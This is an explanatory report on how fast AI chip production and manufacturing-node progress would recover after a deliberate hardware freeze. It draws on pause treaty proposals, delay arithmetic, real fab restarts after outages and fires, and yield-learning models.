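# How quickly chip output and node progress would rebound after a hardware freeze

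## What a hardware freeze would stop, and how to measure the rebound

A hardware freeze is a deliberate, years-long halt or cap on making advanced AI chips, developing better ones, or both. Several plans for pausing AI include one because training the most capable AI systems takes enormous amounts of computation, only a few companies make the chips that do it, and governments can find and inspect a factory far more easily than they can police ideas. But a freeze may end if a treaty lapses, a country withdraws, or governments decide that the danger has passed. The chip industry would then start to recover, and how fast it did so would determine how much time the freeze had gained.

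Recovery can mean that factories regain the output they had when the freeze began, or that the industry catches up to the level it would have reached without the freeze. Because chip output grows so fast, the second kind of recovery may come years after the first, and it might never come.

### From design to finished chip

Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A chip design lays out the transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. Nvidia's Rubin processor has 336 billion of them, according to an entry in the *Transparency bibliography* (2026), an online list of links on AI and chips. Nvidia owns no chip factory, so it sends its designs to a foundry, a company that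 manufactures chips to order. For the most advanced processors, the foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan, whose market share Scher and colleagues put at around 90 percent.

A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, polished discs 30 centimetres across. Machines build up the circuit layer by layer. For each layer, they deposit a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive material, project a pattern onto the coating, etch away the film where the pattern leaves it bare, then clean and measure the wafer. An advanced processor needs a thousand steps or more, and a wafer takes about three months to complete them. The finest patterns require EUV lithography, which prints with extreme ultraviolet light on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A finished wafer carries a few dozen large AI processors, and the yield, the share of them that work, determines how many the fab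 can sell.

The memory comes from other fabs. An AI processor uses data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so it needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which two or three manufacturers make by stacking memory chips and wiring them together vertically. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and several HBM stacks side by side on a densely wired base. After testing, other firms build the packages into servers. A shortage at any of these steps holds up the finished product, so a government could stop AI chip production at the memory or packaging stage while wafer fabs kept making phone processors.

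A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology. TSMC calls its recent nodes N5, N3 and N2, for five, three and two nanometres, although the numbers long ago stopped matching the size of anything on the chip. A new node gives the customer some mix of higher speed, lower power use and more transistors in the same area, which a 2023 Hoover Institution study grouped together as "performance". Moving to a new node takes new recipes for hundreds of manufacturing steps, usually some new machines, and occasionally a new kind of transistor. At N2, TSMC adopted a transistor whose gate, the part that switches the current, wraps all the way around the channel that the current flows through. The Hoover study listed only three companies, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, with fabs for leading-edge logic chips, which compute rather than store data.

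AI chips do not use the newest node. In 2025, Scher and colleagues report, most of them came from versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants could run. Rubin uses N3, though TSMC had begun mass production of N2 in the last quarter of 2025. Phone makers tend to adopt new nodes first, and customers outside AI would go on paying for them during a freeze aimed at AI alone. A white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) explains that foundries serve customers whose demand rises and falls at different times, which keeps expensive equipment full and spreads research costs over many clients. A halt to AI chips would still remove one of the largest sources of funding for the next node.

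### Three kinds of freeze

In an output-only freeze, governments stop or cap chip production while process research continues. In a full freeze, they stop both but leave factories, tools and firms in place. Dismantling also removes the factories and tools and disperses the teams. Real proposals do not fit these types neatly, and the best-developed one fits none of them.

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that prevents anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at every mental task, for as long as safety requires, potentially decades. Their plan centres on a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly fewer than developers used for near-frontier models in 2025. Chip factories would stay open, but under Article VI inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the fabrication of its memory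 and logic through testing, packaging and assembly until it is installed in a declared data centre. Production would stop only at plants where inspectors cannot do this, and would resume once they can. Member states could freely trade chips made for other purposes.

Article VI also lets the agreement's governing council limit the number of AI chips made each year, allowing for the replacement of ageing chips and "modest expansion for approved applications". The limit is meant to keep any country from building up spare factory capacity that it could use to leave the agreement and race ahead. Scher and colleagues treat factories as more dangerous than chips in this respect, because an AI chip lasts only a few years and a factory can make new ones for many. Transfers of chipmaking equipment therefore need the whole council's consent even between members, while chip sales between members have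 a presumption of approval.

The draft restricts research much more than production. Article VIII restricts advances in the fabrication of "AI-relevant chips or chip components" and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. A technical body sorts restricted work into a controlled class, which may proceed under monitoring, and a prohibited class. Scher and colleagues give two reasons: efficient chips make a secret data centre easier to hide because it draws less electricity, and new ways of making chips could break the narrow supply chain that inspection depends on. The draft is therefore the reverse of an output-only freeze, since fabs keep making today's chips while work on better ones slows or stops.

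How much work would stop depends on what "AI-relevant" means, which the draft does not define. AI and phone processors are made on the same nodes, so if the term covers any process that could make an AI chip, Article VIII would apply to nearly all leading-edge process research in the world. Under a narrow definition, it might apply to little beyond AI chip design and packaging, and the next node would arrive on schedule for phones. A broad definition combined with a tight annual cap would come close to a full freeze.

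A milder scheme appears in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* recommends a different plan, Plan A, but also describes Plan S, a shutdown in which AI capabilities stay frozen while chip fabs may keep expanding slowly under heavy regulation. If process research continues, Plan S is the mildest kind of output-only freeze, a cap on growth. *AI 2040* adds that demand for chips would be weaker anyway with AI capabilities frozen. This would make the cap's effect harder to measure, because part of the missing output would be chips that nobody wanted to buy. Lifting the cap would not restore that part until demand recovered.

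Plan A would let computing power grow instead of freezing it. According to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from the research group Forethought, the plan pauses software progress from about 2030 while total computing power grows roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The critics worry about what that computing power would do if the deal collapsed. Their concern is a version of the debate over hardware overhang (computing power that builds up unused during a pause and allows a jump afterwards).

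Some proposals would dismantle the supply chain rather than freeze it. In April 2026 David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, called for governments to "systematically dismantle the compute supply chain", meaning both the advanced chips already in data centres and the factories that make new ones. He suggested that governments buy out the companies, pay owners a premium for stray chips, and monitor people from the industry in case they restarted in secret. He also argued that consumers would lose little except AI, because phones and laptops have hardly improved in recent years. He was vague about how far back the dismantling should go. The same fab can make both AI and phone processors, so closing the plants that make AI processors would also end production of the best phone processors, and governments would have to decide which older fabs to spare. In the discussion around AI 2040,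 some readers wanted to go further by destroying the most advanced lithography machines and the equipment used to build them, and breaking up the engineering teams so that their shared knowledge would disappear.

An earlier essay, *Slowing Moore's Law*, argued that global regulation of chip fabs could delay the emulation of human brains on computers, because chips are made in a few expensive plants that states could easily reach.

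All these planners see a slow rebound as a benefit because it lengthens breakout time, the interval between a country's decision to build a forbidden system and its success. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments decommissioned both the existing chips and the supply chain, a country might need "a decade or more" to build the necessary infrastructure. They don't recommend doing so, because they expect monitoring to work and doubt that the longer breakout time is worth the loss of every AI chip. Their estimate is a judgement with no published calculation behind it. It also concerns one country starting from nothing, perhaps against the resistance of others, which is harder than rebuilding a worldwide industry with every government's approval.

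### How many chips, and how good

A freeze can set back both chip output, the number of chips that factories make in a year, and node progress, the advance from one manufacturing generation to the next. They grow at very different rates and depend on different people and machines, so they may not recover together.

Most recent output figures are forecasts. The *Transparency bibliography* lists a Focus Taiwan report whose headline gives TSMC's expectation that its 2nm capacity will grow 70 percent a year through 2028. Sustained for three years, that rate would multiply capacity nearly fivefold. It doesn't apply to all advanced chips, because 2nm entered mass production only at the end of 2025 and is growing from a small base, while TSMC's older lines grow more slowly or shift to other work. Output can also fall short of capacity, and for AI chips in particular, memory and packaging may be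 the limit. The 70 percent is best taken as the leading foundry's estimate of how fast it can expand its newest process when customers are queuing.

Node progress is slower. TSMC brought its 3nm process to commercial scale in early 2023, according to the Hoover Institution, and 2nm followed nearly three years later, in the last quarter of 2025. TSMC advertises that N2 uses 25 to 30 percent less power than N3E, the improved version of N3, at the same speed, and fits about 15 percent more transistors in the same area. Over the two to three years between the processes, the power saving works out to a gain of roughly 10 to 20 percent a year in computation per watt. AI chips have improved faster than that because designers also change the circuits, use simpler number formats and put more silicon in each package. A ban on process research alone would still allow those design gains, while Article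 VIII of the Scher draft would cut off both process and design gains.

At that pace, a four-year stop to node research would set the industry back about one and a half generations. If output would otherwise have grown 70 percent a year, four years without growth would leave factories with an eighth of the capacity they would have had.

### Remaining delay

Remaining delay is the number of years by which the industry trails its counterfactual trend at a given date. The counterfactual trend is the path that output or technology would have followed without the freeze. If output in 2036 is at the level the trend would have reached in 2031, the remaining delay is five years. The percentage of output lost is a poor measure because the same shortfall can matter much less in a fast-growing industry than in a slow-growing one.

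When the trend grows at a steady annual rate $r$, the delay follows from the ratio between the trend level $T$ and the actual level $A$:

$$D = \frac{\ln(T/A)}{\ln(1+r)}$$

If output is at half its trend level, the industry is 1.3 years behind when trend growth is 70 percent a year and five years behind when it is 15 percent. During a complete halt, output is zero and the formula gives no finite answer, so the lag can be measured only after the restart.

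What would have happened without the freeze can only be estimated, and extending the 2026 boom in a straight line would overstate the losses the freeze caused. Growth of 70 percent a year cannot continue for decades, so some slowdown would have come anyway. A freeze would also probably come with a pause in AI training, which would reduce demand for chips even if every fab stayed open.

The central question is what happens to the delay after the freeze ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple models for AI laboratories that stop enlarging their training runs and later start again. In one, the level of progress that is possible keeps rising during the pause, and the laboratories catch up with it afterward. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a pause of length *t* leaves them behind by *t*. AI Impacts places the truth somewhere between the two and does not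 claim to know where. A chip industry could end up behind by more than the length of the freeze, because machines can deteriorate, engineers can leave and suppliers can close during a halt.

A made-up case shows the difference. Output stands at 100 in 2030 and, without a freeze, would double every two years, or grow 41 percent a year. Governments hold it at 100 until 2034, then lift the cap completely and at once. The table gives output under each outcome, with the remaining delay in brackets.

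| Year | Counterfactual trend | Return to trend | Old rate resumes | Further loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 100 | 100 (0 years) | 100 (0 years) | 100 (0 years) |
| 2034 | 400 | 100 (4 years) | 100 (4 years) | 50 (6 years) |
| 2036 | 800 | 320 (2.7 years) | 200 (4 years) | 100 (6 years) |
| 2038 | 1,600 | 1,010 (1.3 years) | 400 (4 years) | 200 (6 years) |
| 2040 | 3,200 | 3,200 (0 years) | 800 (4 years) | 400 (6 years) |

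To return to trend by 2040, the industry has to double its output every 14 months instead of every 24, which means growing 78 percent a year for six years. The delay cannot shrink without this catch-up growth, meaning growth faster than the counterfactual trend. If the industry merely resumes its old rate, its yearly growth looks healthy, but its absolute shortfall grows from 300 in 2034 to 2,400 in 2040.

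In the further-loss column, the industry has lost so much know-how by 2034 that it restarts at half its old output. It doesn't make 100 units again until 2036, and it stays six years behind from then on. Growth could also be permanently slower after the freeze, for example because fewer firms survive to compete. If output restarted at 100 in 2034 but doubled only every three years, the delay would reach six years in 2040 and eight in 2046, and keep growing.

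The likely outcome depends on whether the underlying curve keeps rising during the freeze. In an output-only freeze it does, at least in part, because researchers go on developing nodes. In a full freeze it would rise only through progress in neighbouring fields, such as materials science or software for running factories. AI Impacts also objects to the catch-up model because organisations learn by doing. A laboratory, for example, does better at a very large training run if it did a somewhat smaller one the year before. The objection applies with some force to chips, since a foundry that had never run N3 in volume would struggle with N2.

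AI Impacts also points out that fast progress after a pause requires the restriction to end suddenly, so the case above removes the cap all at once. If a government instead raised the cap by a fixed amount each year, recovery would be slow even if the industry could grow faster.

Even in the return-to-trend column, the world would have fewer working AI chips in 2040 than it would have had without the freeze, because the column shows chips made per year and the chips in use have accumulated over several years. If each chip lasts four years, the number in use would return to trend only in 2044, when the last chips from the years of reduced output have retired.

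The remaining delay in computing power is an average of the remaining delays in output and node progress, weighted by how fast each was growing. If output follows the same trend of 41 percent a year and better nodes add 15 percent a year to what each chip can do, new computing power per year grows by about 63 percent. If a freeze leaves both output and nodes four years late, computing power is also four years late. If only output is four years late, computing power is 2.9 years late, since every chip that does get made is a modern one. If only nodes are four years late, computing power is 1.1 years late. By that arithmetic the Scher draft, applied without its annual cap and leaving chip design aside, would delay the growth of computing power much less than an output-only freeze of the same length.

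## Restarting fabs that have stood idle

When a freeze ends, the quickest way to make more chips is to run the factories that already exist. The speed of that restart depends on how their owners used them during the freeze. A freeze aimed only at AI chips might leave the wafer fabs busy with phone processors, and AI companies would have to win capacity back from other customers. Fabs would stand idle under a wider halt, or under a cap so low that the permitted chips didn't need all the production lines.

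### Warm idling and cold shutdown

An owner can idle a fab warm or shut it down cold. In warm idling, the clean-room fans, power, cooling, water treatment and vacuum pumps stay on, and technicians continue to maintain the machines. In a cold shutdown, the owner drains the chemicals, purges the gas lines, cuts the power and leaves a small crew to look after the building.

Shutting down machines saves less than one might expect. Chung and Hsieh (2010), in *Interim equipment shutdown planning for a wafer fab during economic downturns*, classified a Taiwanese fab's costs by what they depend on. Depreciation and labour costs continue whether or not a machine runs. Spending on raw wafers and chemicals falls with the number of wafers. Power and waste disposal costs depend on the hours that each machine is on, so switching it off saves money, minus the cost of the parts needed to restart it. The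 fab spent about $3.8 million a month on variable costs. When Chung and Hsieh modelled it at 40 percent of capacity, the more drastic of two shutdown rules that companies were using saved $2 million a month, a little over half of those costs.

Electricity is probably the largest bill in a warm fab after wages. *Slowing Moore's Law* cites one fab that drew 55 to 65 megawatts. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, a year at that rate costs roughly $50 million, though an idle fab needs less. Applied Cost Modeling (2006) reported that production tools used the most electricity in a fab belonging to the memory maker Qimonda, followed by the central utility building and the gas supply. Those tools can save power without shutting down completely. SEMI, the chip equipment industry's association, has standards for an idle mode, in which a tool signals the pumps and other machinery beneath the clean room to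 cut their consumption, and for returning the tool to full performance.

A leading-edge fab costs more to run than these older plants, but far more to replace. *Slowing Moore's Law* cites a 2017 estimate of $20 billion for TSMC's next fab. An owner who expected to restart within a few years would have good reason to keep the fab warm. Under an open-ended ban, with no revenue, the same owner might reasonably give up unless a government covered the running costs. Governments that wanted a slow rebound could require a cold shutdown.

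A sudden loss of heat can damage a fab's building. In February 2021, utilities cut off electricity, gas and water to two fabs in Austin, Texas, because of a winter storm. The fabs belonged to NXP, a Dutch maker of chips for cars and industry. NXP says its tools operate in clean rooms that stay within a degree of their set temperature. As the buildings cooled, copper pipes burst and ruined air-handler coils that NXP had expected to last as long as the fabs. Workers cut through the roof and lowered in replacements with a 350-ton crane.

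An owner who planned the shutdown would drain the pipes first, but the fab would still decay slowly. Seals dry out, residues from corrosive gases react with moisture, bacteria grow in any water left standing, and electronics fail after manufacturers have stopped making spares. Little has been published on how fast this happens in a modern fab, since owners rarely leave expensive tools off for years and then restart them.

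### The order of a restart

A restart begins with restoring the utilities and clean rooms, though a warm fab skips most of this stage. NXP's power, gas and water returned in late February, and its staff then spent several days recovering the safety systems, checking the heating and cooling, and testing the air for dangerous gases. They re-entered the clean rooms on 27 February, 12 days after the shutdown. Contamination can make this stage longer. After a fire in March 2021 at the Naka factory of Renesas, a Japanese maker of car chips, workers cleaned the floor, walls and ceiling and replaced the air filters. The clean room was running again after three weeks, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 5* (2021).

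Technicians then power up each tool, check it for damage and measure how many particles it sheds, including particles as small as a thousandth of the width of a hair. Each NXP fab has just under 1,000 tools, and NXP needed many days to power them up and several more to get them ready for production. The furnaces that heat large batches of wafers tend to be the hardest to recover, and lithography machines sometimes are too, according to FabTime (2017), a newsletter from a company that sells software to fabs. Edwards' *Semiconductor Fab recovers more than 1,400 hours of process tool time* estimates that an unexpected vacuum failure adds six to seven hours of maintenance for each affected tool. Edwards sells vacuum equipment, so its estimate may be too high, but if all 1,000 tools in a fab needed that much maintenance, ten crews working around the clock would take about four weeks.

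Getting most of the tools working again may not be enough to restart a fab. The Taiwanese fab that Chung and Hsieh studied had 83 kinds of workstation, and of the 15 for which they list details, seven had only one machine. If one of those machines fails its checks, every wafer that needs it has to wait.

The whole process is quicker when the shutdown is planned. NXP says that idling one of its fabs for scheduled maintenance takes about a week and restarting it takes another two. Before such a stop, operators move unfinished wafers to "safe spots", points in the process where they can wait without spoiling. That works for short stops, but before a freeze lasting years, an owner would more likely start no new wafers and let the line finish those already in progress.

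Engineers next run test wafers and compare the results with those from before the shutdown. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, Renesas began test production at Naka on 23 and 25 April and resumed mass production about six weeks later, on 1 and 6 June (Renesas, 2011). By then the test chips had matched the pre-earthquake quality and reliability results. A standard reliability test, which runs chips hot for 1,000 hours to expose early failures, also takes about six weeks.

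Customers may insist on their own qualification, testing finished chips before they accept volume deliveries. The test chips take months to make, so a customer who waited for the results before ordering would add five months or more to the restart. A customer short of chips might order immediately and risk having to scrap some wafers, which would often be reasonable if the design and process were unchanged.

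Production wafers then need their usual three months in the fab, although the first ones might go faster, because in a busy fab wafers spend much of their time queuing. Chung and Hsieh use a formula in which, leaving out breakdowns and absent operators, the time a wafer spends at a workstation is

$$\text{time} = \text{processing time} \times \frac{1 - u/2}{1 - u}$$

where $u$ is the share of the time that the machines are busy. At 50 percent use, a wafer spends 1.5 times its processing time there; at 90 percent, it spends 5.5 times. An almost empty line would therefore move its first wafers quickly, though extra inspections would use up some of the gain. Packaging and final testing add perhaps another month for an AI processor, provided that the memory is ready. HBM makers would have to restart their own fabs at the same time.

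Even if every tool passed its checks on the first day, a fab that had emptied its production line would deliver almost nothing for three or four months.

### What happened after real interruptions

The best-documented cases are accidents. The table gives the time from the start of each interruption until production returned to normal, or as near to normal as the company reported.

| Plant | Cause | Production back | Shipments back |
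|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba, Yokkaichi, December 2010 | 0.07-second voltage drop | Close to 100% in 2½ days | About 2 months (forecast) |
| Renesas, Naka, November 2016 | Earthquake | 3 days | Not reported |
| Samsung, Austin, February 2021 | Power cut with some warning | 90% in about 6 weeks | Not reported |
| Toshiba and Western Digital, Yokkaichi, June 2019 | 13-minute power cut | Nearly all tools in about 6 weeks | Not reported |
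| Renesas, Naka, March 2021 | Fire | 14 weeks | About 4 months (forecast) |
| Renesas, Naka, March 2011 | Earthquake | Restarted after 12 weeks | About 6½ months, with help from other plants (forecast) |

A brief power failure can reduce a fab's shipments for months. Toshiba's memory plant at Yokkaichi lost power for 0.07 seconds on 8 December 2010. StorageNewsletter's *Toshiba NAND Fab Suffers Power Outage Last Week* relays reports that production was back to 70 percent the next day, and Toshiba announced a return to nearly normal operation on 10 December. But the company expected to ship 20 percent less flash memory for two months, according to Charette in *IEEE Spectrum*, because the voltage drop had ruined chips partway through production. Although the machines recovered in days, refilling the line took months. After a freeze, shipments would also recover later than the machines, because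 the line would be empty.

The 13-minute power cut in 2019 did more damage. It hit all five fabs at Yokkaichi, and some were still not back to normal two weeks later (TrendForce, *Toshiba Recovering Slower Than Expected from the Power Outage*, 2019). Toshiba had hoped to restore operations by mid-July, and nearly all the equipment was working again by the end of that month (Shilov, *Western Digital*, 2019). Western Digital, which shares the plant's output, expected to lose about six exabytes of flash memory, around half of its quarterly supply, and estimated its own cost at more than $300 million.

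Unlike Yokkaichi, Samsung's Austin fab had notice of its February power cut, so the company was able to protect its equipment and unfinished wafers (Fortune, 2021). Even so, the shutdown affected about 71,000 wafers and cost 300 to 400 billion won. *W400 bil. losses incurred from Austin fab shutdown* (Kim, 2021) reports that Samsung described the fab as fully normalised on 31 March, when it reached 90 percent of production. Samsung had only a few hours' notice, whereas NXP takes a week to idle a fab properly. NXP shut down on 15 February, had resumed only initial operations by 11 March, and lost about a month of production (NXP, 2021).

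The Naka fire is the most useful case for tracing a recovery, because it destroyed equipment and Renesas reported its repairs in detail. Production resumed on 17 April, 29 days after the fire, and capacity had reached 88 percent by the end of May. The last replacement machine, which polishes wafers flat between layers, arrived on 27 May and still had to go through start-up, according to Renesas (2021). The line regained its full production level on 24 June, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021), and the company expected shipments to recover around the third week of July. At the end of March, its chief executive had forecast that normal production would take at least 100 days to restore; it took 97. This suggests that engineers can predict how long a repair will take when they know which machines are missing and can buy new ones.

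Naka's recovery in 2011 was harder. Renesas first aimed to restart part of the factory in July and did so a month early, with more than 2,000 extra workers from outside the company, according to an earlier notice from Renesas (2011). Its forecast that supply would recover by the end of September also counted chips from its other factories and outside foundries, so the table's six and a half months is too short for Naka alone.

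Labour disputes resemble a freeze more closely, because management can see them coming. In May 2026, ahead of a planned 18-day strike, Samsung reduced the number of new wafers entering its Korean fabs and put lithography, etching and cleaning machines on standby. An analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Samsung starts winding down chip production six days before planned 18-day strike* expected restarting and stabilising the lines to take two to three weeks after the strike. A deal averted the strike, so the forecast was never tested. Business Today's *Why chip fabs can’t afford to stop* similarly estimates that a 28-nanometre fab would take two weeks to return to volume production after a seven-day stop.

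In both estimates, recovery takes about as long as the stop, or longer. There is no reason to extend that ratio to stops lasting years, because a fab has a fixed number of tools to check. If the fab stayed warm and kept its staff, restarting it after three years would take more work than after three weeks, but far less than 50 times as much.

### Why a freeze would be harder

All these companies kept their staff, who knew the machines and went back to them within weeks. The next two sections cover how yield and skill change when people spend years away from a running line. The plants were also less demanding than today's leading-edge fabs, and none depended on EUV machines. A 3nm line has more steps and tighter tolerances, and its EUV machines would be hard to keep working without regular use.

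Naka also relied on outside help in 2021, when as many as 1,600 people a day from equipment makers, materials suppliers and builders worked there. The 2011 disaster stopped production at some suppliers too, including Sumco and Shin-Etsu, the two main Japanese makers of silicon wafers. Evertiq reported that by the end of May supply of 300-millimetre wafers was close to its old level and stocks had covered the gap. In both years, suppliers still had customers elsewhere and a reason to stay in business. After a worldwide freeze, every chipmaker would call for the same service engineers at the same time. If ten fabs each needed as much help as Naka did at its peak, they would need 16,000 people a day, after years in which equipment makers had received few orders.

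Few fabs have restarted after more than a year idle, and the clearest example barely counts as a restart. Renesas closed its factory in Kofu, Japan, in October 2014 and decided in May 2022 to reopen it to make power chips. According to Renesas, it held an opening ceremony in April 2024 and planned mass production for 2025. The old plant processed 150- and 200-millimetre wafers, while the new one uses 300-millimetre wafers. Data Center Dynamics reports that the company installed a new clean room and the latest equipment for about 90 billion yen ($587 million). The refurbishment took a year, whereas building a comparable fab would have taken several years and cost hundreds of billions of yen.

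Reusing the Kofu building saved Renesas a good deal of money and perhaps two years, but almost everything used to make chips there was new. The case doesn't show whether the old tools would have worked, because Renesas wanted a different product on a different wafer size. Production also didn't start quickly once the plant was ready. In April 2025 the fab was one of several new ones in Japan that stood inactive (Chiang and Li, 2025, *Japan’s chip buildout stalls as new fabs sit idle*). Two months later Renesas scaled back its power-chip business after a setback in electric vehicles (Chiang and Wang, 2025, *Renesas delays US$20 billion revenue goal, scales back power chip plans*). Weak demand can keep a restored fab idle even if its equipment works, and makers of AI chips could face weak demand if limits on AI training outlasted the freeze.

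There seems to be no documented case of a leading-edge fab that sat idle for a year or more and then restarted with its old tools, so estimates of recovery after a long freeze have to extrapolate from interruptions of a few months.

### Output in the first year

A rough calculation distinguishes the production rate at the end of the first year from the total number of chips customers receive during that year. It assumes that a chip takes four months from wafer start to finished package and that yield is back at its old level.

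| State of the fab | Wafer starts | Monthly output after 12 months | Total output in first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, staff still in place, like Naka in 2021 | Begin after 1 month, full by month 3 | 100% | 50% of a normal year |
| Warm, idle for several years | Begin after 3 months, reach 80% by month 9 | About 67% | About 14% |
| Cold, needing a refit like Kofu's | Begin after 12 months | 0% | 0% |

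The first row closely follows the Naka recovery. The second is a guess about a fab that needs longer checks and lacks some machines or people. Its total is low mainly because output begins only in the eighth month, and output is still climbing at the end of the year. If customers also insisted on testing finished chips before placing volume orders, the first saleable chips would arrive only in the thirteenth month.

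A cap that let every line keep running at reduced volume would avoid most of this. Owners could switch off surplus machines of each type while the rest kept producing good wafers, so the process would stay qualified. To restore the old volume, owners would restart the idle machines, which could take a few weeks, and then wait the usual months for the extra wafers to pass through the line.

Restarting warm fabs could plausibly restore between two-thirds and all of their old monthly output within a year. Even so, a fab that regained its old rate one year after a four-year halt would be five years behind the trend it would have followed without the halt.

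## Yield learning and how much of it a halt erases

The estimate of first-year output after a freeze may be too high because it assumes a restarted fab's yield would be back at its old level from the first wafer. A new manufacturing process has so many defects at first that few large chips work, and a foundry typically needs a year or more of steady production to remove those defects. If a halt undid part of that work, a fab could have every machine running again and still get far fewer working chips from each wafer than before.

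Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how fast a chip fab loses this kind of experience. Economists have measured the loss in shipyards, aircraft factories and car plants, but they disagree about how large it was.

### Defects and chip size

A fatal defect is a flaw, such as a stray particle or a broken wire, that stops a chip from working. Defect density is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre of wafer. If defects land at random, a chip of area $A$ on a wafer with defect density $D$ catches $A \times D$ of them on average, and the yield, the share that catch none, is

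$$Y = e^{-A \times D}$$

Yield falls quickly as chips get larger. The largest AI processors cover about 8 square centimetres, close to the most a lithography machine can print in one exposure, while a phone processor is nearer to 1 square centimetre.

| Defects per cm² | Phone chip, 1 cm² | AI chip, 8 cm² | AI chip, 8 cm², with salvage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% | 74% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% | 46% |
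| 0.3 | 74% | 9% | 26% |

The last column accounts for makers salvaging partly defective chips. An AI processor consists mostly of many copies of the same computing core, so the maker can switch off a broken core and sell the chip with slightly fewer. The column assumes that a chip with one defect can still be sold if the defect falls in the cores, which occupy four-fifths of the chip's area. This multiplies the yield by $1 + 0.8 \times A \times D$. Some real designs tolerate more than that. Defects also tend to cluster, and several on the same chip ruin only that chip, so real yields are usually somewhat better than the simple formula predicts.

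Defects reduce the output of large chips far more than small ones, even with salvage. When defect density doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, a phone chip maker loses about a tenth of its output, while an AI chip maker loses 55 percent, or 38 percent with salvage. A halt that damaged yield would therefore reduce output most for AI chips, the freeze's target.

### Bringing defects down

Yield learning is the work of finding and removing the causes of defects. Engineers inspect wafers between steps, test the finished chips and map which ones failed. A ring of dead chips near the wafer's edge, for example, might mean that an etching machine works unevenly. They change a setting, run more wafers and check whether the ring has gone. If a fault shows up only in the finished chip, they have to wait the full three months of processing to see whether the change worked. Simulation can't replace these trials,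 because a small change in one step can cause defects hundreds of steps later, and some faults are so rare that only volume production exposes them.

TSMC reported that its N7 (seven-nanometre) node was down to 0.09 defects per square centimetre three quarters after high-volume production began, according to AnandTech's *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*. At that density the formula gives a yield of 49 percent for an 8 cm² chip. AnandTech calls anything below 0.5 usually good, but at 0.5 fewer than 2 percent of chips that size would be free of defects, so a process that is good enough for phone chips can still be nearly useless for the largest AI processors.

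Each recent node has also started from a better position than the one before. N5 had fewer defects than N7 at the same point in its development. In April 2025, two quarters before N2 was due to enter mass production, TSMC reported that N2's defect density was lower than that of N3, N5 and N7 at the same stage, even though N2 uses a new type of transistor (Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*). These comparisons come from TSMC's presentations to customers, and the company chose what to show, so the curves are more useful for their direction than for exact values.

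Some yield learning carries over from one node to the next. According to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Talks 7nm, 5nm, Yield, And Next-Gen 5G And HPC Packaging*, TSMC said that defects on N7 fell faster than on any earlier process because of what it had learned on N10, a short-lived node that served largely as practice. A foundry that had lost its proficiency with N3 during a freeze would still know a good deal from N5 and N7, and might have learned more from research lines that kept running.

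### The learning curve, with and without forgetting

Economists describe this kind of improvement with a learning curve, in which unit cost falls by a fixed share each time cumulative output doubles. T. P. Wright noticed the pattern in aircraft production in 1936, and his figure of 20 percent per doubling became a rule of thumb among engineers. In symbols,

$$c = c_1 E^{-b}$$

where $c$ is the cost of the next unit, $c_1$ the cost of the first and $E$ the firm's experience. The learning rate is $1 - 2^{-b}$, so a 20 percent rate means $b = 0.32$.

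In Wright's version, $E$ is simply the number of units the firm has ever made. It can never shrink, so a firm that stopped for ten years would restart at exactly its old cost. To allow for organizational forgetting, the loss of production know-how when output falls or stops, Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple used a different measure of experience in 1990:

$$E_t = \delta E_{t-1} + q_{t-1}$$

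Here $q$ is the month's output and $\delta$ is the monthly retention, the share of experience that carries over from one month to the next. Production adds to the stock of experience, which otherwise shrinks over time.

No experience is added during a complete halt, so after 36 months the stock is down to $\delta^{36}$ of what it was. The size of the setback depends heavily on monthly retention, $\delta$. If retention is 0.96, 23 percent of the experience is left, and at a 20 percent learning rate unit cost is about 60 percent higher than before the halt. If retention is 0.99, 70 percent is left and unit cost is 12 percent higher.

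A fab pays roughly the same to process a wafer however many of its chips work, so the cost of a good chip rises as yield falls. A 60 percent rise in cost would therefore mean that the yield of an 8 cm² chip had dropped from 45 to 28 percent, and a 12 percent rise would mean a drop to 40 percent. The earlier estimate was that a warm fab idle for several years would produce 14 percent of a normal year's output in its first year after restarting. With a yield of 28 percent, that would fall to about 9 percent.

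Production rebuilds the lost experience. Suppose the fab had run steadily long enough for its experience to level off, and it returns to its old volume on the day the halt ends. With retention of 0.96, it would have 53 percent of its old experience a year after restarting, and its costs would be 23 percent above the old level. After two years, costs would still be 12 percent above the old level. A fab that restarted at a fraction of its old volume would relearn more slowly, which is a problem if customers are waiting for the yield to improve before they order.

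### Ships, aircraft and cars

How much learning a halt erases depends mostly on the monthly retention rate, the share of experience kept from one month to the next. Published estimates range from about 0.75 to 1. Argote, Beckman and Epple studied American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo design, during the Second World War. They concluded that the yards lost 15 to 25 percent of their experience a month, according to *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, an online essay on the research. At 20 percent a month, a yard that stopped work would have kept 7 percent of its experience after a year.

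Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used primary records from the US National Archives and found much lower rates of forgetting. The records allowed him to control for the mix of ships each yard built. A yard needs more hours when it switches to a more complicated ship, and an analyst who ignores the switch will count the extra hours as forgetting. Thompson concluded that the true rate "may well be zero". *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* puts his estimates at 3 to 6 percent a month and says a yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year, but that is true only near 6 percent. At 3 percent, the yard would still have 69 percent of its knowledge after a year.

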